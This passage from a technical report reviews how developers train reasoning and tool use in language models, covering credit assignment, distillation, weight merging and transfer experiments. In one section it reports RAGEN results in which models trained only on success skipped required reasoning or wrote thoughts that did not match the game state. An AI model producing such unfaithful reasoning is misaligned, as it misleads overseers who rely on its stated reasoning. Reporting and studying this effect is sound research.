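These comparisons show that tools and training together produce better answers, but not that the models became better at reasoning, since one model had an interpreter during the test and the other didn't. ReTool's cold-start model is a fairer baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning added, because it had the interpreter too. It scored 40.9%. Reinforcement learning added another 26 points, but that gain could reflect better thinking, better code or better choices about when to use each.

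### What a tool adds to the answers a model can reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a proof that tools extend what a model can do. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning on text alone mostly makes a model's existing solutions more probable and rarely finds new ones. Lin and Xu start from this finding and ask whether a tool removes the limit.

The paper defines a model's empirical support as the set of trajectories it produces with at least some small probability ε. Its theorem states that, for some ε and some family of problems, giving a text-only model a tool adds trajectories to its support and removes none.

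The "something more" comes from an artificial problem in which a black box assigns each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool can query the box, but a model without the tool has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the tool-using model produces a correct trajectory y with probability p(y), the text-only model produces it with probability p(y) × 2⁻ᵐ. When m is 256, the output length of a common cryptographic function, 2⁻ᵐ is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Any ε between the two models' probabilities of producing y separates them.

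The proof assumes that both systems contain the same language model, that the tool is deterministic, and that no amount of thought can replace it. The last assumption is true of a random box by construction but not of most mathematics. The other half of the proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the tool-using model loses nothing because it can always decline to call the tool. This shows that each text-only solution keeps a probability above zero, but the proof needs that probability to stay above ε. By the end of training, ReTool's model used code in nearly 98% of its answers. If ε is 1%, a text-only solution that once appeared in 2% of attempts could easily fall below it in such a model. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that training with the tool does not push text-only solutions below ε.

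According to a second theorem, for any limit on tokens, some problem is large enough that a model can carry out a given method with a tool but not without one. For example, a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking them one by one in a chain of thought would take many millions. This theorem is closer to real conditions than the first, but it covers only whether the model can carry out a particular method. A text-only model might still reach the answer by a shorter method, as a pupil can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with a formula instead of one at a time.

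Lin and Xu also tested the idea with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. On 512 hard competition problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. The version with a code interpreter solved 82.0% and the text-only version 68.4%. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the version with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. On problems that another AI model had rated as needing mathematical insight more than computation, the version with the interpreter still led by about 9 percentage points. However, it had also gone through additional reinforcement learning that the text-only version had not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

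The theorem gives developers a good reason to train reasoning and tool use together, because a model can plan differently when it can leave the counting to a program. But it attributes the gain to the tool, which supplies something that reasoning alone cannot. This matters for the ladder because the model's own reasoning may be no better afterwards, just as a calculator lets a student solve problems that were out of reach without necessarily improving the student's mental arithmetic.

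### A shared reward does not make a shared ability

One reward can train more than one ability, just as a single pretraining objective teaches a model both French grammar and organic chemistry. Jiang and colleagues apply one form of GRPO to mathematics, factual questions, database queries, visual reasoning, web search and software repair, though querying a database and inspecting a photograph are clearly different skills.

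Let u be the sum of the policy gradient's terms for thought tokens and v the sum of its terms for tool calls. The update moves the weights in the direction u + v. For a small update, the improvement in the tool calls is proportional to v·(u + v), which equals v·v + v·u. The v·v part comes from the tool calls' own terms and is never negative. The v·u part comes from training the thoughts, and it is positive if u and v point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict.

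The formula uses the same advantages for u and v but does not determine the angle between them. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the two abilities help each other, and researchers have measured such angles in trained models.

### Credit for the thought or for the call

A single reward at the end also gives little information about which steps led to it. In the example with four attempts, the model searched in attempts 1 and 3, whose advantages are +1 and −1. It relied on memory in attempts 2 and 4, whose advantages are −1 and +1. If the attempts are equally long, the update favours neither searching nor relying on memory, even though a search would have prevented the error in attempt 2. The update does favour running a program, which the model did in both successful attempts and only one of the failures. Over thousands of questions, training would come to favour good searches,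 but slowly.

Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. According to Chenchen Zhang, a typical reasoning attempt is a single turn of 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agent tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-repair setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong call at turn 3 makes the task fail, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal about each action, relative to the noise, is about 100 times weaker in a 100-turn task than in a one-turn task.

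One remedy is to restart an attempt from the middle. Suppose the algorithm restarts attempt 3 just after the search and samples four new continuations. If three succeed, the search was probably sound and the mistake came later. Restarting is fairly simple for a chain of thought. For an agent, the developer must also restore the environment, which is possible for a copy of a software project but not for a live website that has already taken a booking.

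Without such a restart, the record of an attempt may not be enough, even in principle, to tell whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a small example. An agent takes an action in half its attempts, skips it in the other half, and succeeds every time. A hidden condition that isn't in the record determines whether it takes the action. If the attempts with the action would have failed without it, the action helps on average. If the attempts without the action would have failed with it, the action does harm on average. The records are identical in both cases. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods that try to assign credit more finely, and Zhang and colleagues still call the problem "largely unsolved" for long tasks.

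This problem especially affects thoughts, because an agent can sometimes succeed while reasoning badly. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated online shop, with at most five turns per attempt. When thinking earned no extra reward, the models often came to choose actions with little thought, even though the prompt required reasoning. When the reward depended only on success, some wrote thoughts that didn't match the state of the game. The researchers suspect that the games were simple enough for shallow strategies to work. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about large models on hard tasks, but they do show that a shared reward can reinforce actions while the reasoning that accompanies them gets worse.

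In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) identified a subtler version they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the problem. To detect it, they took a passage of reasoning and checked which of 64 prompts made it most probable. If reasoning has collapsed into templates, this check picks the prompt the passage came from only about 1.6% of the time, which is chance.

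They attribute the collapse to low variance in the rewards. When a group's rewards are nearly equal, the signal from the task almost vanishes, but the penalties that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its text varied do not weaken in the same way. These penalties, which do not depend on the problem, then dominate the update. Training only on prompts with widely varying rewards reduced the collapse and improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. The degree to which reasoning depended on the problem also correlated with final performance, at 0.39. This modestly supports the idea that agents need real reasoning and suggests that a shared reward does not reliably produce it.

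### Short tasks and long work

Most of these experiments involve very little agency. On the 2025 AIME, Lin and Xu's standard tool-using model ran code an average of 1.3 times per problem. Jiang and colleagues timed their software on tasks of four or five turns. Search-R1's only tool is a search engine, and its searches don't change Wikipedia, so a poor query only uses up one of the model's permitted actions.

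Longer tasks include actions that the agent cannot undo. RAGEN's games included Sokoban, in which a player who pushes a box into the wrong corner cannot get it out. An agent that deletes a file or emails a customer faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model trained to look up facts has had no practice with irreversible actions, however well it coordinates its thoughts and queries.

The policy gradient has the same form for a trajectory of 500 tokens and one of 500,000, but this is no reason to expect skill at short tasks to carry over to long ones. Whether it does depends on which tasks developers include in their pipelines, and on how well the model learns from a reward that may arrive only after hundreds of actions.

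## What developers report about their training recipes

In all the developers' published recipes below, the model learns to think and call tools in the same trajectory. Developers disagree much more about whether mathematics problems and long agent tasks belong in the same reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek combined them in 2025 and separated them again in 2026.

### Thinking and tool calls in one trajectory

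OpenAI was training reasoning and tool use together less than a year after it presented the ladder to its staff. OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025 as its first reasoning models that could use and combine all of ChatGPT's tools. It used reinforcement learning to teach them how to use tools and to reason about when to use them, so deciding to run a search was part of the reasoning. In one of the company's examples, a user asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model searches for utility data, writes a program to make a forecast, draws a graph and explains the result. The models can also crop or transform an image in the middle of a chain of thought, according to a summary of their system card (a safety document) from OpenAI (2025).

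This is joint training in the strictest sense, but the agency involved was modest, since the models typically answered in under a minute. In the launch announcement, OpenAI didn't specify the stages of training, the share of tasks that involved tools, or whether the models first learned to reason without them. OpenAI did say that it was "converging" the reasoning of its o-series with the conversational abilities and tool use of its GPT series. This suggests that the company had until then developed reasoning and tool use largely in separate lines of models, and that the ladder describes this history fairly well.

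DeepSeek has disclosed more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how the company obtained its first trajectories that combined thinking with tool calls. DeepSeek already had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning. For the cold start, it wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task) telling the model that it could run Python up to 20 times while thinking. The model followed these instructions unreliably, but it sometimes produced the kind of trajectory DeepSeek wanted, which reinforcement learning could then reward. DeepSeek could therefore teach the two skills from separate examples and combine them, unreliably at first, with a written instruction.

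The model also has to keep its earlier reasoning between tool calls. DeepSeek's R1 discarded its reasoning when a new message arrived. With tools, this would force the model to reason through the whole problem again after every call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it only when the user writes again. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, has a context window of a million tokens and keeps all its reasoning throughout any conversation that involves tools. These rules matter more as tasks get longer, because an agent that repeatedly loses its plan would struggle to work for days.

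### Mixing reasoning problems and agent tasks in one run

A model can think and call tools in the same trajectory without ever meeting a pure mathematics problem in the same training run. DeepSeek-V3.2 did both, but only after DeepSeek had trained the abilities apart:

1. DeepSeek made several copies of one base model and trained each into a specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning. Three specialised in reasoning (mathematics, programming and general logic) and three in agent tasks (coding, search and general tool use). Others covered writing and answering questions.
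2. The specialists generated examples, and a new model learned from them by imitation. It came out only slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields.
3. The new model then went through thousands of steps of mixed reinforcement learning, which combined reasoning problems, agent tasks and training on human preferences in one stage. This effectively closed the remaining gap.

DeepSeek says it used the mixed stage because this balanced performance across the domains and avoided catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. DeepSeek associates that problem with training in several successive stages.

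The agent tasks included about 50,000 searches, 25,000 software repairs, 6,000 problems for a code interpreter and 4,400 general tasks in artificial environments, such as planning a three-day trip within a budget. *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares a model trained only on the general tasks with one whose agent training covered only code and search. Training on the general tasks brought large gains on three tests of tool use, while training on code and search brought none. Even among agent tasks, then, practice at one kind did not automatically help with another.

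DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with reinforcement learning on reasoning data alone. It scored 96.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.1% for the standard model. DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty on long answers and added training in mathematical proof for this version, so the higher score doesn't show that agent tasks held the standard model back. V3.2-Speciale is still evidence that a leading developer could build a reasoning-only model as a separate product in late 2025, when joint training was already common.

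The Chinese company Zhipu AI organised its training in an order much like OpenAI's ladder. *GLM-5* (2026), its paper with Tsinghua University, describes reinforcement learning with a reasoning stage, then an agentic stage, then a general stage for qualities such as accuracy and natural style. However, the reasoning stage already included tools. It mixed mathematics, science, programming and "tool-integrated reasoning" in roughly equal parts. The tool problems were difficult mathematics and science questions, and new questions Zhipu designed to be solved with tools. The company reports steady gains in all four areas.

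The agentic stage then covered terminal work, multi-step searches, and more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. GLM-5's stages thus separate short problems, with or without tools, from long agent tasks. If this order reflects a real difference between abilities, the difference is between using a tool and sustaining a long piece of work. That would fit OpenAI's fuller description of an agent better than its one-line definition.

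Zhipu warns that optimising for one objective after another can gradually erode skills from earlier stages. Its explanation doesn't give the size of the loss or identify which stage damaged which skill, so it isn't clear that agent training in particular harmed reasoning. As a remedy, Zhipu added a final round of on-policy distillation, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from earlier stages as teachers. For the previous generation, GLM-4.5, the company had instead trained separate experts in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then trained one model on examples from all of them.

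### How on-policy distillation works

In the simplest kind of distillation, a student model imitates a teacher model's text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point. The student therefore gets guidance in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

DeepSeek made this the main way of combining abilities in its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage. The company first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own area. DeepSeek also trained different specialists to reason at different lengths. More than ten of these models then served as teachers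 for a single student, which learned by minimising

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ).

Here θ stands for the student's weights, π_θ for the student's probabilities and π_Eᵢ for those of teacher i. The number wᵢ sets how much that teacher counts. D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At one point in a trajectory, after text h, it equals

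D = Σᵥ π_θ(v | h) · log [π_θ(v | h) / π_E(v | h)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the student is working on the Wright brothers question and its next token will begin either a search or an answer from memory. The student gives searching a probability of 40% and answering from memory 60%, while its teacher, the agent specialist, gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 with natural logarithms, mainly because the student gives answering from memory a much higher probability than the teacher does. If training raises the student's probability of searching to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

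A version that takes less computation uses only the token the student sampled. The logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's replaces the advantage in the policy-gradient formula. In the example, a search would receive log(0.9/0.4), about +0.8, and an answer from memory log(0.1/0.6), about −1.8. Zhipu used this version for GLM-5. It needs only one attempt per question because each attempt is compared with the teacher instead of with a group of other attempts. DeepSeek considers the estimate too noisy and says it often makes training unstable, so it calculated the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

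Both versions ease the credit-assignment problem because the student no longer depends on one reward at the end. In the earlier example with four attempts, a sensible search received an advantage of −1 because the model later miscounted a leap day. A teacher that favoured the search would still favour it, whatever happened afterwards. However, the specialists had to learn from rewards, so distillation passes on their solution but doesn't show how they found it.

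The formula sums over all the teachers, but DeepSeek sorts its training examples by teacher, which suggests that each example has one relevant specialist. A mathematics problem would go to the mathematics teacher, and a software repair to a coding or agent teacher. DeepSeek therefore trained reasoning and agency in separate reinforcement learning runs for DeepSeek-V4, then distilled both into the student in one run.

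DeepSeek says it made the change because distillation largely avoids the performance losses that developers often see when they merge weights or use mixed reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, it had praised its mixed stage for avoiding forgetting. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one compared mixed training with successive stages and the later one with distillation. DeepSeek doesn't report a head-to-head test alongside the explanation, so the explanation is evidence of the company's experience more than a measurement of how much reasoning and agency interfere with each other.

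### Merging the weights of specialists

A developer can also combine specialists without training a student. The Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did this for the largest of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which it released in November. It trained specialists in five areas: search, office-style "knowledge work", tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance where appropriate. The search specialist alternated between thoughts and tool calls, and the tool-use and knowledge-work specialists also reasoned and acted in the same trajectory. The reasoning specialist gave one response, without such interaction, to each of about 7,500 hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding.

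The team then combined the specialists' task vectors, which are the differences between each specialist's weights and the shared starting model's. K2-Horizon's method averages each weight's change over only the specialists that changed it. If the reasoning specialist raised a weight by 0.3 and the other four left it alone, the merged change would be 0.3, whereas a simple average over all five would reduce it to 0.06. If two specialists changed the weight by 0.3 and 0.1, the merged change would be 0.2. For the parts of the network that process every token, where all the specialists' changes overlap, the team used a more elaborate method that combines rotations of the weight matrices.

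Merging took a few minutes and preserved most of what the specialists had learned:

| Test | Content | Starting model | Relevant specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval | Office work | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service with tools | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
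| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 37.8 | No specialist | 46.1 |

The merged model kept almost all of the reasoning specialist's gain on Humanity's Last Exam after the team added the changes from three agent specialists, so the updates were largely compatible. It also did better than the search specialist at search, and it improved on terminal tasks for which the team had trained no specialist. This suggests that some skills helped others, though the scores don't show which. But the merged model lost about a third of the gain in banking tool use, so there was some interference too.

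The specialists had also stayed close to their common starting point. Reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of their weight matrices by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. The specialists presumably still shared most of what they had learned in pretraining, which makes it less surprising that their weights were compatible.

The K2-Horizon team trained specialists separately, though it concedes that mixed training has a major advantage. A model can immediately use what it learns in one domain in all the others, which speeds up overall progress. But failures can also spread between domains, and some domains can improve rapidly at the expense of others. The team decided not to spend its time stabilising a mixed run. Specialists also need less computing power each, and different teams can train them on different clusters with their own settings. The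 team describes the work as preparation for mixed training in future.

These reasons count against treating specialists as evidence that reasoning and agency are independent, because the team kept the two apart partly in the expectation that they would affect each other. After the merger, the team also ran supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens to repair remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. This took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning, so K2-Horizon's final abilities came from much more than adding five sets of weights.

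Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, took a similar approach with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. According to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained expert models for different domains in parallel, then combined them by merging both models and data. Within agent training, however, it mixed tasks from more than 20 domains in each batch because it wanted skills that would carry over to unfamiliar tools.

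### Agent trajectories before reinforcement learning

The specialists' shared starting model may already have been trained on many examples of agent behaviour. Developers increasingly add these examples in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model still learns to predict the next token but trains on longer and more carefully selected material. Meituan argues that this is necessary because long records of tool use are extremely scarce in ordinary text, and a model unfamiliar with them explores inefficiently during reinforcement learning.

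Meituan therefore created trajectories in two ways. It took texts that describe procedures, such as tutorials, and rewrote their steps as conversations in which a model calls tools. It also built small software environments, picked a series of tools that depend on one another, wrote a task that required them, and confirmed that the series worked by running the code. To teach planning, Meituan took completed trajectories, generated alternative actions at each step, and trained the model to reason about which to choose. The data used to train the model to predict text therefore already combined reasoning and action.

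Meituan compared its new mid-training recipe with its old one on τ²-Bench, a test of handling customer-service requests with tools, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The model with the additional agent data scored higher, which suggests that it had a wider range of successful behaviour for reinforcement learning to build on.

GLM-5 and K2-Horizon also learned from agent trajectories in mid-training. The K2-Horizon team introduced them in the first of its four mid-training stages instead of saving them for post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports moving the data even earlier, into pretraining, after a model without it did poorly on most agent tests.

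Zhipu, Meituan and the K2-Horizon team all began teaching agent behaviour before they started reinforcement learning on reasoning. This counts against the idea that developers work like the one in the invented example who trained in separate stages and made no progress on agency until reasoning was complete. The labels on the three developers' later stages make the two abilities look more separate than they were in training.

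### Convenience and necessity

Developers often separate training stages for practical reasons. A software repair task needs an environment to run in and takes much longer than a mathematics problem. When Zhipu trained agents in the usual way, chips sat idle until the slowest attempts finished. It therefore built a system for the agentic stage that generates attempts and updates the model independently. As a result, some attempts come from slightly older versions of the model. In the reasoning stage, it used only attempts from the current version. A company might well separate two kinds of task for these reasons even if both trained the same ability.

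Training two abilities in the same run is weak evidence that they are a single ability, since DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed stage also covered human preferences alongside reasoning and tool use. Developers want one product that does many things, so they have to combine the training at some stage.

A successful pipeline also doesn't show that its order was necessary. Zhipu put reasoning first, and Meituan states that agents need strong thinking as a foundation, which is close to Altman's claim that reasoners enable agents. To test that claim, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models in the opposite order or without the reasoning stage. In one relevant comparison, using its smaller models, the K2-Horizon team found that coding specialists did better when they started from a model already trained on mathematics than from the mid-trained base. This supports the weaker reading of Altman's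 claim, that reasoning makes further skills easier to acquire. However, coding is only partly an agent skill, and the models that started from mathematics had also had more training.

Agreement among the recipes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers borrow from one another. Zhipu used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to identify training problems that were hard but solvable. The K2-Horizon team generated much of its fine-tuning data with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. A model that imitates trajectories from a jointly trained model inherits some of the effects of that joint training, even if its own developer trained reasoning and agentic skills separately. The detailed recipes also all come from developers who release their models' weights, and the companies with the strongest models may train them differently.

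The table shows how closely each recipe joins the two abilities.

| Model | Thoughts and tool calls in one trajectory? | Reasoning problems and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run? | How the abilities came together in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Yes | Not stated in the launch announcement | Reinforcement learning with tools; stages not stated in the announcement |
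| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Yes | Yes, after separate runs for the specialists | Imitation of specialists, then mixed reinforcement learning |
| *GLM-5* | Yes | Partly: short tool problems joined the reasoning stage, while long agent tasks had their own | Successive stages, then on-policy distillation from earlier checkpoints |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Yes | No, separate specialists | On-policy distillation from more than ten teachers |
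| *K2-Horizon* (largest model) | Yes for the agent specialists, no for the reasoning specialist | No, separate specialists | Merged weights, then supervised fine-tuning |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | Yes | No, separate experts by domain | Merged models and data |

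## Experiments that train one ability and test the other

A clean test of transfer between reasoning and agency compares a model trained on only one of them with an otherwise identical model without that training. Few published experiments do this. Some add reasoning data and agent data in the same step, and others compare models that started from different weights. Most of the mathematics experiments also let the model run code, so they train some tool use alongside reasoning.

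### Yandex's reasoning stage

The Russian company Yandex reports large gains on agent tasks after what it calls a reasoning stage. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, this was the last stage of the model's pretraining, covered 280 billion tokens, and emphasized hard problems in mathematics and programming. Yandex gave the versions from before and after this stage the same cold start on agent examples, then tested both.

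| Test | What the model has to do | Before the stage (%) | After the stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real bugs in open-source software | 31.0 | 54.2 |
| VitaBench | Help users through simulated everyday services | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Plan a trip that meets a list of conditions | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Handle customer-service requests with tools | 69.1 | 73.8 |
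| BFCL | Call the right function with the right inputs | 67.8 | 69.2 |

Software repair improved most, while scores barely changed on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which mainly tests whether a model can write correct tool calls. If the stage had contained only reasoning problems, this would be good evidence that reasoning helps with long agent tasks but matters little for single tool calls.

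However, the stage also contained tool use. Yandex lists tool trajectories among its data, including about 7 billion tokens from simulated databases in which an agent finds, changes and deletes records. The data also included software engineering examples and about 1 billion tokens of multi-step web searches. These are a small share of the 280 billion tokens, but they resemble the agent tests much more closely than mathematics problems do.

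To separate the two ingredients, Yandex would need four versions of the model. It gives SWE-bench Verified scores for only two of them:

| | Without tool trajectories | With tool trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the reasoning data** | 31.0% (before the stage) | No score |
| **With the reasoning data** | Trained, but no score published | 54.2% (after the stage) |

The effect of reasoning alone is the difference between the two versions in the left-hand column. The published scores are on the diagonal, where reasoning and tool use both change at once.

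Some of Yandex's other results suggest that reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. After a cold start, the later version led the earlier one by only 3.8 percentage points on a 2026 mathematics tournament and 6.6 points on competitive programming. The cold start had evidently brought out much of the earlier version's reasoning too. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but a lead of 4 to 7 points in reasoning seems too small to fully explain a lead of 23 points in software repair. But when Yandex tested the software-engineering examples separately, they added only 3 points to its software evaluation. The other tool data and practice at following long texts may also have contributed, or the reasoning and tool data may have been more useful together than apart.

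Yandex trained an early version of its model on the reasoning data without tool trajectories, and it did poorly on most agent tests. Yandex compared it with a Qwen base model from Alibaba after giving both the same cold start. The two models had different pretraining, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the missing tool data hurt performance. The gap narrowed substantially when Yandex added tool trajectories to its own model, which is more informative.

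In another comparison, Yandex ran reinforcement learning on model versions pretrained with and without agent data. The version with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level. This design isolates the effect of agent data, although Yandex gives no figures. The result suggests that reasoning data cannot simply replace practice in using tools.

### Agent training for a model that already reasons

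Training on agent trajectories can produce a gain as large as Yandex's without a separate stage of reasoning problems. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 agent trajectories. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on the computer-terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its average over seven agent tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%.

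Qwen3-32B could already reason at length before answering, so it fits the ladder's description of a reasoner that is not yet much of an agent. The result shows how much such a model still had to learn about acting as an agent. But the training trajectories contained a stronger model's decisions as well as its tool calls, so Qwen3-32B may also have learned to reason better about agent tasks.

In these experiments too, agency behaves like several skills rather than one. Raoof and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 trajectories each, drawing the tasks from 95 sources. Training on artificial bug repairs produced the best score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, 32.3%, but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Training on questions from Super User, a forum about computer problems, produced 13.3% on the SWE-bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek found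 that training on code and search did not improve scores on three other tests of tool use. If practice at one agent task carries over so unevenly to others, the measured transfer from mathematics to "agency" will depend heavily on which agent test the researchers choose.

### Better mathematics without better function calling

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. The Microsoft Research team started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, and avoided teaching it to reason during supervised fine-tuning. That stage used 165,000 examples of function calls, along with examples of instruction following and ordinary conversation. The team then applied reinforcement learning only on mathematics, using 42,000 problems with whole-number answers, and let the model run Python as it worked.

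| Test | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 69.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 42.1 | 60.9 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 83.4 |

The model gained 77 points on the 2024 AIME and almost 19 on science questions, but lost about 2 on function calling. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "strong generalization" to tool use, based on a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which scored 57.6% on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. The model had already beaten that score before reinforcement learning on mathematics began, and the paper later acknowledges that function calling didn't improve.

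The lack of improvement is more striking because this training favoured clean tool calls. With ordinary GRPO, about 10% of the calls in the model's correctly answered attempts contained errors, since a right answer earned the full reward regardless of the code's quality. Shang and colleagues therefore sampled 32 attempts at each problem and trained on 16, favouring those with fewer tool errors among the correct ones. The model practised calling Python extensively and its error rate fell, but its score for calling other functions did not improve.

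The flat BFCL score may have less interesting explanations. The supervised examples may already have taught the model most of what it could learn about the test. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, which scores 79.3% on the 2024 AIME, reaches only 61.5% on BFCL. The researchers also used BFCL's standard prompt instead of the one from training, so the model may not have reasoned the way it had learned to.

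The comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning, since it tests the same model before and after. But, as with ReTool, it can't separate better reasoning from better tool use, because the model could also use Python on the science questions. A second run on the same mathematics problems without the interpreter would help separate the two.

The model before reinforcement learning is also a problem for the ladder. It called functions slightly better than Alibaba's finished reasoning model but solved almost no AIME problems. If good function calling is enough to make a model an agent, this model was an agent but not a reasoner, a combination the ladder excludes. It would still fall well short of OpenAI's fuller description of an agent.

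### Mathematics with Python and questions in other subjects

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether interleaved thinking learned on mathematics carries over to other subjects. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter, then tested them on science questions, questions about university-level theorems, and WebInstruct, a collection covering many subjects.

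Without any training, the 7-billion-parameter comparison model did worse with the Python interpreter, scoring 52.3% on WebInstruct compared with 60.4% without it. The model trained on mathematics scored 73.6% with Python. The other two tests showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on the science questions. Accuracy also improved on questions in biology and philosophy, where Python is presumably less useful than in physics.

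Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned general patterns of tool use that don't depend on the subject. The philosophy result is at least as much evidence of better reasoning. A model trained on the same problems in text alone could have shown which explanation was right, but the experiment didn't include one. The comparison is also looser than a true before-and-after test, because Chen and colleagues trained their models directly from base versions but describe the untrained models as instruction-tuned.

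In one of the paper's additional experiments, this transfer largely disappeared when the researchers removed the full method's prompt template, which put thoughts, tool calls and replies in separate sections. Without the template, the trained 7-billion-parameter model still scored 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 3.2% for the untrained model. But its WebInstruct score was only 61.4%, about the same as the untrained model's score without tools.

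All of these tests consist of questions with short answers. During training, the model could exchange messages with the interpreter at most five times per problem at first, and ten times later. The study therefore has little bearing on whether the same training would help a model repair software.

### Household tasks and science questions

To test for transfer in the other direction, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent might have to find a cloth, clean it in the sink and put it in a cabinet, within 50 steps. The usual training has two stages. The model first imitates an expert's actions and then practises the tasks by reinforcement learning. The researchers also devised a stage of "critical" training, in which the model learns to judge actions:

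1. They take a situation from an expert's successful attempt and ask the original model what it would do there.
2. If its action differs from the expert's, they show the model both actions in random order.
3. The model reasons about which is better and chooses one.
4. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and 0.1 for another permitted action, with a penalty if it leaves out the required format. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains.

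None of the ALFWorld training included mathematics or science. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training in ALFWorld | Success in ALFWorld (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 86.9 | 51.5 |
| Imitation | 85.7 | 87.0 | 44.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 87.1 | 52.4 |
| Critical training only | 62.1 | 87.7 | 53.4 |

The usual two stages nearly doubled the model's success at household tasks, but its reasoning scores ended about where they began. A model can evidently become much better at one kind of agent task without becoming better at mathematics or science. The evidence is weaker for mathematics because the model started at 87% and had limited room to improve.

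The science scores fell by about 7 points after imitation and recovered after reinforcement learning, which started from the imitation model. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the expert examples, which are short and consist mostly of actions, so that imitating them disrupts the model's habit of reasoning at length. In one physics problem, the imitation model rambled for almost 38,000 characters before guessing wrong, while the model with critical training solved it in under 11,000. If this explanation is right, the drop came more from the style of the examples than from learning to act, because further practice at acting reversed it.

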